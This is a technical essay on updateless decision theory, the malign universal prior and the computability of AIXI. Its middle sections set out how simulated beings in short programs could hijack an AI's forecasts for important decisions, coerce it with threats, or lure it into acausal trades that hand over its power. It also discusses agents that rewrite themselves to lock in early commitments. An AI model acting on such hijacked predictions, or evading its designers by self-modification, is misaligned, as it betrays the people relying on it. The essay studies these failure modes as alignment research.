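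A reviewer commenting beneath the essay accepts that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, and would keep the prior fixed for physics while letting the agent learn about logic. Such an agent could stop paying Omega when the offer depends on a digit of π. But Lizard World is a hypothesis about physics, so it would keep its prior weight.

### Updating after a delay

Demski's second criterion, Eventual Learning, changes the agent instead of the prior. At time $t$ the agent makes the decision that an updateless agent with the prior $P_{f(t)}$ would make, where $f$ grows without limit. If $f(t)=t$, it is an ordinary updating agent. Demski intends $f$ to grow more slowly, so that the agent is updateless about recent events but eventually accepts old ones as settled.

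Suppose the agent decides once a week and $f(t)$ is $t/10$, rounded down. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent has never accepted the latest result by the time it decides, so it pays each time. If Omega keeps using the toss from week 1, the agent accepts the result in week 10 and stops paying.

The lizards lose their influence in a similar way. Suppose $lR$ is a million times as large as $4{,}950\,e$, and each week on Earth provides two bits of evidence against Lizard World. Ten weeks of evidence are just enough to reverse the inequality, and the agent takes this evidence into account from week 100.

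This agent is not consistent over time. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, paying forever in the single-coin mugging is worth 495,000 dollars before the toss, and the first nine weeks account for only about 43,000 of that. The agent judges by its original prior until week 10, so at the start it would give up as much as 452,000 dollars to bind itself to keep paying. For the same reason, it would bind itself to please the lizards. The delay gives the agent time to make its earliest and worst beliefs permanent, so its designers would have to stop it from rewriting itself.

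Demski's critic argues that any agent that departs from updateless choice has an incentive to turn itself into an updateless one. Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would avoid rewriting themselves either. A year later, Demski and colleagues proved that an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if it chooses its whole policy at once and its utility depends only on what the policy does. This is because any policy that has the agent rewrite itself behaves outwardly like some policy that doesn't.

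The assumption holds if the lizards reward conduct, but not if they inspect the reasoning behind it. The theorem is not evidence that the agent behaves well, because an agent that burns money for the lizards every week also has no wish to change. Demski and colleagues describe the early prior as "terrible" for agents that can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs, and they offer only conjectures about what would make such agents stable.

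Eventual Learning would let the agent get some of the gains from being updateless. In the discussion of the 2024 essay, Demski suggested accepting Omega's offer finitely many times, or some fraction of the time, so that the agent doesn't sacrifice too much in any one world. A commenter replied that this spreads the conflict over several decisions without removing it, since in each one the agent still has to choose between using what it has learned and keeping to its plan.

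### Bargaining between hypotheses

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested to Demski that one could treat the choice of policy as a negotiation between representatives of each hypothesis. John Nash's solution, the standard one in game theory, is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* applies this to an agent that has 500 dollars and that Omega will approach five times, always about the same coin. For simplicity, each side gets nothing if they fail to agree.

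| Payments on tails | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6.15 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6.10 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The bargain is to pay twice. At even odds this gives an average wealth of 10,400 dollars, compared with 25,250 for paying all five times. An ordinary updateless agent would pay exactly twice only if it gave heads a probability of 1/101, which is not the prior this agent believes. At that probability a gain of 10,000 dollars on heads just balances a loss of 100 on tails, so all six policies tie and paying twice is no better than the others.

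The example assumes that both sides get nothing without an agreement. If each side would instead keep its 500 dollars, the tails side could only lose by paying, so it would never agree. Demski acknowledges this and imagines that the muggings are part of some larger deal.

*Geometric UDT* turns the idea into a definite rule. Without an agreement, the agent would follow $\pi_0$, the policy of an updating agent. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

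$$\prod_h\big(\mathbb{E}[U\mid h,\pi]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid h,\pi_0]\big),$$

where $h$ runs over the hypotheses. It has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis worse off, because, as a commenter noticed, two losses multiply to a positive number.

With fully nosy puppy and rainbow lovers, $\pi_0$ gives 100 units of value if people love rainbows and 90 if they love puppies. No policy improves on both, so the machine gives people what they value. Under the designers' even odds, this has an expected value of 95, and the machine has passed up an expected value of 100. Demski calls the even odds the "honest" prior and the weights that would justify the bargain the "fair" prior. The fair prior here gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 0.47.

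Whether bargaining protects the agent from lizards depends on what the lizards reward. If they reward burning money on Earth, the agent doesn't burn it unless some other part of the policy makes up for the loss, because an updating agent keeps its money and burning it would leave the Earth hypothesis worse off. But the original lizards reward updating behaviour, which $\pi_0$ already prescribes. Paying Omega would forfeit $R$ and leave the Lizard World hypothesis worse off, so the rule gives the lizards a veto and the agent refuses the mugging as before. Demski asked in 2024 whether a fair bargain could largely ignore such worlds for being too greedy, but this version of bargaining doesn't ignore them.

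A very broad prior causes a worse problem. When two hypotheses assign exactly opposite utilities, whatever benefits one harms the other. Neither can gain under any permitted policy, so the product is always zero and the agent is indifferent between real improvements and no agreement. Demski points out that if every hypothesis has such an opposite, there are no improvements at all. A universal prior with rewards between 0 and 1 has these opposites, because for each program that gives the reward $r$ there is another that gives $1-r$. Leike and Hutter's finding that every policy is Pareto optimal also implies that there are no improvements. The agent can then do no better than act as an updating agent would.

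As a remedy, Demski tentatively suggests requiring agreement only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, which designers would choose so that it very probably includes human values. This means the designers themselves would decide which worlds count.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), let an agent revise its prior for reasons other than ordinary evidence, such as thinking of a possibility it had missed. The agent then asks what prior it should have had at the beginning, given everything it can now conceive of. Among the policies consistent with what it has already done, it follows the one that is best under that prior.

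They illustrate this with a game of Chicken, in which each of two players can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor, which can predict her policy and moves first. If she would dare whatever happens, the predictor does best to swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. She commits to daring, and then sees the predictor dare.

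Alice now realizes for the first time that a predictor might be crazy and dare regardless of her policy. Let $c$ be the probability she now thinks she should have given this at the start. A policy of always daring is worth $-10c$, and a policy of swerving when the predictor dares is worth $-1$, so she swerves if $c$ is above 0.1. Alice is still not updating, because she doesn't count the predictor's move as evidence that it is crazy. If $c$ is 0.05, she dares even though she can see that they will crash.

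A sane predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that Alice will swerve as soon as she thinks of crazy predictors, it can dare so that she thinks of them. She then gets minus 1 against an opponent that would otherwise have swerved. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't in general be both safe from this kind of exploitation and optimal by its revised prior. If $c$ is 0.5, Alice expects minus 5 if she refuses to reconsider and minus 1 if she reconsiders. They prefer the agent that reconsiders and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

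The agent loses some consistency because it may abandon a commitment that its opponents' behaviour depended on. It may also want to prevent itself from later changing its mind, for example if it expects to acquire beliefs it doesn't now endorse, or if others would respond better to a policy that can't change. Macé and colleagues leave a rigorous treatment of these cases to future work.

A universal prior already gives weight to every computable world, so an ideal agent that has one has no computable world left to discover and could lower $l$ only by changing its principles for setting priors. Macé and colleagues want to allow for such changes, but they treat the principles as given in their model.

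Suppose the agent decides on reflection that a short program is a poor reason to take Lizard World seriously, and divides $l$ by a million. It may then accept Omega's offer. But an agent that adopted the principle "give less weight to worlds that I have seen no sign of" would effectively have updated, and would refuse Omega after tails. The agent needs a way to distinguish the two kinds of revision. A commenter on Demski's essay doubted that any general rule could do this safely, since someone might punish exactly the revisions that the agent considers harmless. The lizards, for instance, could reward agents that never reconsider their principles. If $l$ times that reward were large enough, an agent that still used its original weights would decide not to reconsider them.

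## Simulated agents inside the universal prior

Demski gave the imaginary lizards no reason to care how an agent on Earth behaves. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described beings who would have one. They live in universes that short programs describe, and they want to influence anyone who makes important decisions with a universal prior. If they succeed, the prior's predictions serve their purposes, so Christiano called the prior "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument, starting with a forecaster.

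### How the beings get into the forecast

Suppose the forecaster wants to predict what a certain person will type next. One program simulates our universe from the beginning and reads off what the person types. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and pass on the result. The second program is less direct, but it can still be shorter, and the prior depends only on a program's length.

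Xu illustrates this with a version of Python in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. A program with 1,000 letters then takes 10,000. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so a programmer can write exec the long way and put the ordinary program in quotation marks after it, using little more than 1,000 characters.

A very short program can simulate a universe. On a favourable reference machine, Xu counts about 4 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern, and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. Xu guesses that a universe with intelligent life needs between 10 and 1,000 bytes.

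The inhabitants of a simulated universe may work out their own physics and realise that programs simulating their universe contribute to the universal prior. They can't see where such a program reads its output, but they can guess the simplest places and control several at once. We could try the same thing. The prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron. Programs like that are too long to have much weight in the prior, so the inhabitants would look for simpler ones. They would make those programs print accurate predictions until somebody relied on the predictions for an important decision, and then print whatever suited the inhabitants.

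For this to work, their program has to compete with the intended one. Let $K_w$ be the bits needed to describe our universe and $K_p$ the bits needed to point to one keyboard in it. Let $K_b$ be the bits for the beings' universe and its output rule, and $d$ the bits they lose by dividing their effort among many targets. Their program has more weight if

$$K_b+d<K_w+K_p.$$

The beings can keep $d$ down by ignoring most targets, because they care only about important decisions made with a reference machine on which their own universe is simple. Xu guesses that one universe in a million to one in a billion uses such a machine, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring the rest saves them 30 to 40 bits.

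Suppose $K_b$ is 16 bits more than $K_w$, $K_p$ is 100 bits and $d$ is 70 bits. The beings are then ahead by 14 bits, a factor of about 16,000. If only one such civilisation in a million would try, they lose 20 bits and end up 6 bits behind.

Only two claims in the argument are proved: every computable universe has positive weight, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. The rest is informal, including the claims that life evolves in such small universes, that its descendants want influence elsewhere, and that $d$ is low enough. Another reviewer of Xu's essay complained that nobody had tried to estimate how many short programs contain such beings and how many contain people who use the prior to make decisions.

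### Objections from computation, competition and data

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then outputs lies need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because it contains no instruction to lie. The program only has to describe the universe that produces the beings, who decide to lie.

A more serious difficulty is that the universal prior is uncomputable. Beings in a computable universe can't calculate it or simulate anyone who does. They could study people who use approximations, but a practical approximation would probably favour fast programs, and the program containing these beings has to run a whole universe first. Christiano, in the discussion of Xu's essay, doubts that uncomputability is essential. He expects simulated agents to cause the same problem with reflective oracles, and for someone in a computable universe who only estimates features of the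 prior by mathematical reasoning.

The beings would also have rivals with other aims, whose influence might cancel theirs. Xu replies that weights fall so quickly with program length that one simple universe may dominate. Even 100 equally matched civilisations could share the opportunity if each acted with 1 percent probability, and each would lose fewer than seven bits by doing so.

Solomonoff's error bound seems to offer better protection, though the errors it allows can come late. A reviewer of Xu's essay argued that, with enough data, no program can keep distorting the forecasts in a computable world that doesn't react to them. But Christiano pointed out that the beings could save their lies for important decisions where feedback never comes, or comes only after a catastrophe. The reviewer accepted that feedback was close to the central issue. Christiano thought the problem unlikely to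 be very important in realistic cases.

### Whether believing the prior is an error

Cole Wyeth long rejected the argument for a different reason. He held that if the universal prior is the right one and implies that we are probably in a simulation, we should take that seriously and not regard it as an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth describes giving up part of this view after conversations with several researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat.

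The prior doesn't include the fact that the observer is part of the world, so a stream of observations could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The intended program therefore needs extra bits to locate a robot's sensors, although we know that anything reasoning about our universe must be somewhere in it. If simulators care only about decision makers, the program that contains them doesn't have to encode much of this information.

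In her review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar diagnosis through a story. Wizards summon an enormously intelligent being with no memories. It soon understands the laws of their world, but not why it woke up as the summoned being instead of a milkmaid. The best explanation it finds is that somebody is simulating its point of view in particular, so it starts working out what the simulators want.

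Kosoy thinks this could happen to any agent that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own actions and observations, and can reason well enough about other civilisations. If so, the problem isn't specific to Solomonoff's prior, and penalising slow programs may not remove it. Kosoy would remove the "bridge rules", the part of a hypothesis that connects the world to the agent's observations, as Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, does. Christiano doubted this was enough, since the true hypothesis might still be more than 30 bits behind. Kosoy asked what the simulators could still explain better once only the laws of physics were left. The review presents this as an intuitive picture and leaves the formal analysis for later.

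Wei Dai had tried to convince Wyeth with a bit count. Suppose the real world and the simulators' world share the laws $P$ but have different starting conditions, $I_R$ and $I_S$. The two descriptions of what the agent sees have lengths of about

$$K(P)+K(I_R\mid P)+K(\text{place in the real world}),$$

$$K(P)+K(I_S\mid P)+K(\text{place in a simulation}).$$

The simulators' technology doesn't lengthen the description, because it develops from $I_S$. Dai concluded that a trillion simulations, each weighing about as much as the original, would together far outweigh it. Wyeth denies that the number of simulations multiplies the weight in this way. Picking out one simulation among a trillion can take about 40 bits, which would cancel the advantage.

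Wyeth also expects the agent to eventually learn that nobody is interfering. The simulators would act after pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. There are at most about two million descriptions of 20 bits or less, so such moments must become rare, though perhaps only after many years. Dai thought simulators could get around this by stopping old simulations and starting new ones from the agent's latest situation.

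Wyeth now sees no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument but still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple and produce life fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take too many bits. Its inhabitants would also need great computing power and a strong interest in other universes.

### From forecasts to policies

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) attributes the problem to asking for probabilities alone. In its example, people ask a superintelligent oracle whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight their alien neighbours or if they give up territory. The oracle thinks it is probably in one of millions of simulations that take little compute, whose makers will show it a happy president if it recommends surrender, so it does. But the decision matters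 far more in the original world, where it determines who controls a large part of the universe, so the people should have asked for probabilities weighted by importance.

An updateless agent that ranks policies by their consequences in whole worlds includes this weighting. Let $r$ be the weight of the real world and $s$ the weight of the simulators' world. Resisting the simulators is worth $G$ in the real world, and obeying them earns a reward $B$ in theirs. The agent resists if

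$$rG>sB.$$

If $s$ is 1,000 times $r$, the agent still resists when $G$ is more than 1,000 times $B$. In this calculation, no program needs extra bits to point to the agent's camera, so the simulators may lose the advantage that Kosoy and Wyeth identified. They could regain some of it if the definition made every program mark the places where it consults the policy.

The size of $B$ depends on the utility function. If the agent wants only rewards in its own percepts, as AIXI does, simulators can easily supply the maximum. If it wants people to flourish, the simulators have to make people flourish. Christiano commented under Xu's essay that evaluating policies by their consequences seems to avoid the problem. He argued that the malign hypotheses may dominate predictions of his experiences, but not what he considers morally valuable. Kosoy replied that this was partly true of updateless decision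 theory, which infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to formalise. Christiano also warned that the malign hypotheses regain their influence if the designers define the utility function through such predictions, for example by using the prior to predict a human's judgements.

So far, an updating agent with the same prior and utility function would make the same choice as an updateless one, because the real and simulated agents see the same things and the simulators respond to what the simulated agent does. Updating and updateless agents choose differently when the simulators predict the agent's policy before deciding whether to simulate the agent.

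### Refusing threats

Suppose the simulators threaten a loss $T$ if the agent disobeys. Simulation costs them something, so most would not bother with an agent that they expect to refuse. Let $c$ be the share, by weight, that would simulate and punish it anyway. A policy of refusing has the higher ex ante value if

$$rG>c\,sT.$$

If $s$ is 1,000 times $r$ and $T$ equals $G$, the updateless agent refuses when $c$ is below one in 1,000. An updating agent that treats the simulators' decision as already made leaves $c$ out of its calculation, so it gives in.

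A commenter on Wyeth's post defended this kind of refusal, arguing that the simulators will invade the prior only if the agent would act on the invasion, so the agent shouldn't act on it. On this view, the problem is mainly one of decision theory, and causal and evidential agents suffer from it because their decision theories are faulty. Another commenter objected that an agent needs a model of its situation before any decision theory can help. That model comes from the prior, and a malign hypothesis in it looks like any other belief about the world. The first commenter replied by reasoning about what would follow if the agent ignored the simulators, but admitted that nobody had formalised this kind of reasoning. The inequality above has the same gap, because it takes as given how the simulators' decision depends on the policy.

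Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a related attack and recommends keeping most AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. An ideal updateless agent with a universal prior can't follow this advice, because it evaluates its policy in every computable world. Correcting false beliefs isn't enough either. As a commenter there points out, a superintelligence could really run a million copies of the agent, and the agent would then be right to believe it was probably a copy.

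### Accepting offers

Refusal works against threats because they are useless against an agent that ignores them. Simulators who instead reliably reward obedience are proposing an acausal trade, in which two parties who can never interact each do something for the other because each can predict that the other will do its part. An updateless agent accepts the trade if $sB>rG$, just as it pays Omega.

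Another commenter on Wyeth's post thought this was the best way to understand Christiano's argument. The agent is making a good trade if the universal prior is correct, but it is being cheated if the prior gives too much weight to universes that are a few bits simpler. With a gap of ten bits, which a change of reference machine could create, the agent will give up everything it values in its own universe for slightly more than a thousandth as much in the simpler one.

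Wyeth answered that a causal decision theorist makes no such trades, because it considers only the consequences of its actions in the universe it believes it is in. If its prior is wrong about which universe that is, it should learn this from experience, at least once a promised reward fails to arrive. Threats could remain credible for longer, since an agent that obeys them never tests them. The commenter replied that the agent might do something irreversible before it discovers its mistake, such as handing over all its power.

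An updateless agent may never get this correction. When it sees evidence that it is in the real world, it discounts rewards available only in simulations that match what it has seen. But beings who can work out its whole policy don't need to reproduce its experiences. They can create something it values anywhere in their universe, in return for what it would do after seeing that evidence. Their offer is still worth as much after the evidence as it was at the start, as with the worlds that reward updating.

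Wyeth's objection to early commitment in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* therefore applies to these trades too. A better decision theory can stop the agent from rewarding threats, but it gives the agent no reason to refuse a trade that looks good under its weights, even if those weights are mistaken.

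## How uncomputable the optimal policy is

The arguments so far have assumed an ideal updateless agent with unlimited computing power. No computer can find this agent's policy exactly, but some uncomputable things can be approximated and others can't, so it matters how uncomputable the policy is. Leike and Hutter propose, as a minimum standard for an ideal agent, that a computer with unlimited time should at least be able to approach what the agent would do. Their results are about AIXI, but they are also relevant to an updateless agent, because AIXI's policy has the highest ex ante value when there are no predictors.

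### Levels of computability

The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. No program can do this correctly for every program. But a simple program can make a guess that ends up right. It starts with "no", runs the given program, and changes the guess to "yes" if that program stops. The guess changes at most once, but there is no general way to tell whether a "no" is final, even after a trillion steps.

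A problem is limit computable if some program can produce a series of answers that converges to the right one. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which gives a preliminary answer whenever you stop it.

Some problems are harder than this. Suppose we want to know whether a program halts on every input. It may have halted on the first million inputs and still be running on the next one. No method of guessing is sure to settle on the right answer for every program unless it can use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers any question about whether an ordinary program halts. With the oracle, we could guess "yes", check the inputs one by one, and change the guess to "no" if we found one on which the program runs forever.

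The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by the form of the question:

$$\exists k:\ \text{the program stops within } k \text{ steps},$$

$$\forall i\,\exists k:\ \text{on input } i \text{, the program stops within } k \text{ steps}.$$

Each further switch between "there is" and "for all" allows harder problems. In the standard notation, computable problems are $\Delta^0_1$ and limit-computable ones are $\Delta^0_2$. The next level, $\Delta^0_3$, contains the problems that are limit computable with a halting oracle.

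### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's $M(x)$ is lower semicomputable, which means a computer can approach it from below. The computer runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The running total never exceeds $M(x)$, but we can't compute how much further it will rise, because programs that are still running may print $x$ later.

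$M$ itself is not computable. If it were, a program could generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which $M$ gives a probability of at most one half. $M$ would then give the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But because a program generates the sequence, domination keeps this probability at or above some fixed positive number, and $2^{-t}$ eventually falls below any such number. If the number is $2^{-100}$, the contradiction appears at the 101st bit.

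Forecasts are harder to approximate than $M$, because a forecast is a ratio, $M(x1)/M(x)$, and the estimates of both parts keep rising. If the estimate of $M(x1)$ rises from 0.01 to 0.02 while the estimate of $M(x)$ rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the estimated forecast falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Leike and Hutter show that these conditional probabilities are limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

Ex ante values don't require this division. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the highest ex ante value is lower semicomputable under fairly general conditions. A computer could therefore confirm that some policy is worth at least 0.3, and no later calculation would overturn this. They also note that conditioning on observations often destroys lower semicomputability.

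The advantage for an updateless agent is small, because choosing between two policies means comparing two rising estimates, and which one is higher can change. An updating agent can also skip dividing by the probability of its observations, since this doesn't affect how it ranks its actions.

### Why ties are hard

The highest value AIXI can expect after each action is limit computable. If one action is better than the others, its estimate eventually stays the highest. But if two actions have exactly the same value, the order of their estimates may keep changing, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest current estimate may never settle on one.

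The agent could break ties with a rule, such as choosing the action that comes first alphabetically. But to apply the rule, it has to know that there is a tie, which is harder to establish than which of two unequal numbers is larger. Leike and Hutter's upper bound for AIXI is therefore one level above limit computable. A machine with a halting oracle could approach AIXI's policy.

They construct an environment in which ties really are this hard. It gives the agent the number of a program, and the agent chooses between two actions. Action β earns a reward of 1 forever. Action α earns the same only if the program halts on a hidden input, which is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. The actions tie exactly when the program halts on every input. An agent that prefers α in a tie has to determine whether the program does so, which is not limit computable. An agent that prefers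 β in a tie can always take β, so all the difficulty in this environment comes from the rule for ties.

Leike and Hutter also prove that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If a program computed AIXI's policy, another program could simulate that policy and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows it, but 1 forever once the agent deviates. AIXI would get no reward in this world, and its expected future reward would fall toward 0. The world fits everything AIXI has seen, so its weight never drops below its prior weight $w$, and deviating has an expected value of at least $w$. Once AIXI's expected reward from following the policy falls below $w$, it should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy. The proof uses only histories that the policy reaches, so it covers every policy with the highest ex ante value.

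### Settling for nearly optimal

An agent that accepts a small loss, $\varepsilon$, can avoid having to detect ties by keeping its current choice until another action looks better by a clear margin. Because the estimates converge, it switches only finitely many times. Leike and Hutter prove that some policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after every history is limit computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives this result for any prior that a computer can approximate from below, including the dogmatic priors.

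The margin can also shrink over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little value by giving up exact optimality. Leike and Hutter use the same method to build a limit-computable variant of BayesExp, the exploring agent. With suitable discounting, its average shortfall from the best available value still goes to zero.

However, nearly optimal policies can be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that puts most of the weight on one world. This world gives the agent the number of a program. Action α then gives reward 1/2 forever. If the agent takes action β, the world runs the program and gives reward 1 forever once it halts. If the program never halts, the agent never receives another percept. The actions differ in value by at least 1/8, so a policy within 1/9 of optimal has to choose β exactly when the program halts. Computing such a policy would solve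 the halting problem. Whether the same is true on every reference machine is an open question.

### Worlds that may end

AIXI's mixture includes semimeasures, the worlds that may stop producing percepts, because, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can identify and remove them.

There are two ways to count rewards in these worlds. The recursive value, the one used so far, multiplies each reward by the probability that the world lasts long enough to pay it. Hutter's original definition of AIXI used the iterative value:

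$$W^{\pi}_{\nu}=(1-\gamma)\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\sum_{k=1}^{m}\gamma^{k-1}r_k .$$

This multiplies every reward by the probability that the world lasts until step $m$, then lets $m$ grow without limit, so a reward counts only if the world never ends.

Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and the world then ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues forever with no further reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, the recursive values are 0.1 for α and 0.001 for β. The iterative values are 0 and 0.001, so an agent that uses them chooses β and gives up 99 percent of the available reward.

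Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive value because it correctly measures expected reward and is easier to compute. The recursive estimate never falls as the calculation includes more steps, since each step adds a reward of zero or more. The iterative estimate can fall when more worlds end. In the example, the iterative estimate for α is 0.1 after one step and 0 after two.

The table gives the known upper bounds. The first row is for an agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends.

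| Agent | Best policy | Policy within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with recursive value | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| AIXI with iterative value | Limit computable with a stronger oracle | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

The first row shows that planning isn't the main obstacle. An agent that knows its environment can ignore the distant future, where discounting makes the rewards negligible, and search the rest. AIXI can't do this because it has to plan in a mixture that no computer can evaluate exactly.

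Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's best policy is uncomputable and at most one level above limit computable. This leaves open whether it is limit computable, although they present "AIXI is not limit computable" as a main result. They prove that result only for the iterative value on a specially built reference machine and, for the recursive value, for the best policy in one particular environment with a fixed rule for ties.

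The recursive value also depends on how we interpret the missing probability in a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as the probability that the agent dies. They prove that, under the recursive value, death is equivalent to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, so the zero point of the reward scale matters. If staying alive gives a reward of 0.8 per step, the agent avoids death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive gives −0.2 and the agent prefers to die. In worlds that never end, the same subtraction would not change any choice.

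Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance and assuming the worst rewards that could follow. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the recursive value again, but otherwise the agent's choice can change. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the world before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. The recursive value is 1 for always playing safe and 2/3 for always taking the risk. But if the lowest possible reward is 1, the worst case is a reward of 1 at each missing step, which raises the value of always taking the risk to 4/3.

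### A table of actions is enough

No computable policy has the highest ex ante value, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that computable policies come arbitrarily close to it. To construct such a policy, we can write AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps into a table and take any fixed action after that. This policy is computable because a program can contain any finite table, and its ex ante value differs from AIXI's by at most $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 steps are enough to come within 0.01. If there are two possible percepts, the table has about 18 trillion entries. With $\gamma=0.99$, it has to cover 459 steps and has more than $10^{138}$ entries.

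This is consistent with the result about policies within 1/9 of optimal. That result applies to policies that are nearly optimal after every history, while the table policy has to be nearly optimal only at the start and may perform badly from step 45 on. For an updateless agent, the relevant requirement is near-optimality at the start.

The weaker requirement gives little protection in unlikely worlds. If our world has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, a policy could lose everything in our world and still be within 0.01 of the highest ex ante value. With $\gamma=0.9$, the table would have to cover 665 steps to guarantee that the table policy loses less than $2^{-101}$.

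### Finding the table

The theorem shows that a good table exists, but not how to find it. Similarly, the answer to any single yes-or-no question is computable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct. We may still not know which program that is.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers agents with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. For any particular $m$, the best policy is a finite table and therefore computable. However, the paper proves that no single program can take $m$ as input and return the best policy for every $m$, whichever reference machine defines the prior.

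On the machine that made nearly optimal policies uncomputable, we could solve the halting problem with a program that takes any $\varepsilon$ and returns a table whose ex ante value is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest. To learn whether a particular program halts, we would choose an $\varepsilon$ smaller than the ex ante value lost by a mistake about that program, and check whether the agent chooses β in the resulting table.

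A computer can still search for a good table. It keeps one table as its current choice and calculates rising lower bounds on the values of all tables. It switches only when another table's bound exceeds the current table's by at least 0.005. Since no value exceeds 1, it switches at most 200 times, and the last table it chooses is within 0.01 of the best possible value. But the calculation never shows whether the last switch has happened, because a program that is still running might later add value to another table.

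*From AGI to ASI* notes that algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. This guarantee doesn't establish how close a particular approximation is to AIXI.

### When worlds can consult the policy

All these theorems assume that the environment responds only to the actions the agent takes. If the environment contains predictors, an early reward can depend on what the agent would do much later, so a policy that copies only the first 44 steps of a good policy might lose nearly all of the good policy's value.

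Part of the result still holds, by a different argument, if worlds are programs that can look up the policy's action at any history and rewards are never negative. A program can make only finitely many lookups before it outputs any given reward. All but 0.01 of a policy's ex ante value therefore depends on finitely many of its instructions, and a table containing those instructions has at least the policy's value minus 0.01. Computable policies still come as close as we like to the highest possible value, even if no policy reaches it, and the search with at most 200 switches still works. But we can no longer use the discount factor to calculate how large the table has to be.

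The proof that AIXI is uncomputable doesn't carry over easily to updateless policies, because it relies on the agent learning to predict its own rewards and then acting on what it has learned. With reflective oracles, some agents that reason about equally powerful agents are limit computable, but they treat the other agents' strategies as given. No published result appears to place the best updateless policy in the hierarchy when worlds contain predictors.

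## What an approximating agent commits itself to

A computer can only approximate the universal prior, and the approximation changes as the computer searches for programs. Over time it finds more programs for each world, some of them shorter than the earlier ones, so the weights rise. An updating agent can act on its current weights and switch to better ones later, but an updateless agent has to follow the best policy under its prior, so its designers must specify which stage of the search counts as the prior.

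In the mugging between two programs, the agent pays in world A if B's description is less than about 6.6 bits longer than A's. Suppose the shortest program found for B is 10 bits longer than A's after an hour of searching, but only 3 bits longer after a week. An agent bound by the weights it had after an hour refuses forever, while one bound by the weights it had after a week pays. An updating agent with 20 bits of evidence for A refuses at both times.

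The latest weights are the closest to the prior the agent is meant to have, but a longer calculation can also reveal facts that the agent would have done better to ignore, such as the digit of π that Omega uses instead of a coin. An agent that recomputes its whole policy whenever it learns something by calculation loses the bargains that depend on those facts.

### Closeness at the start and closeness everywhere

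Computable policies can come as close as we like to the highest ex ante value, so designers might bind the agent to one of them and accept a small shortfall, $\varepsilon$. Without predictors, we can work out what this guarantees once a particular history $h$ has occurred. Write $\xi(h)$ for the prior probability of the percepts in $h$, given the agent's actions. If a policy reaches $h$ at step $t$, what it does from then on adds $\gamma^{t-1}\,\xi(h)\,V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ to its ex ante value. Now replace the policy's instructions from $h$ onwards with the best possible ones. Only the last factor changes, and the ex ante value can rise by at most $\varepsilon$, because the policy was already that close to the optimum. Therefore

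$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}\,\xi(h)}.$$

The left side is what the agent can lose from $h$ onwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. If we discount that loss back to the first step, it is at most $\varepsilon/\xi(h)$.

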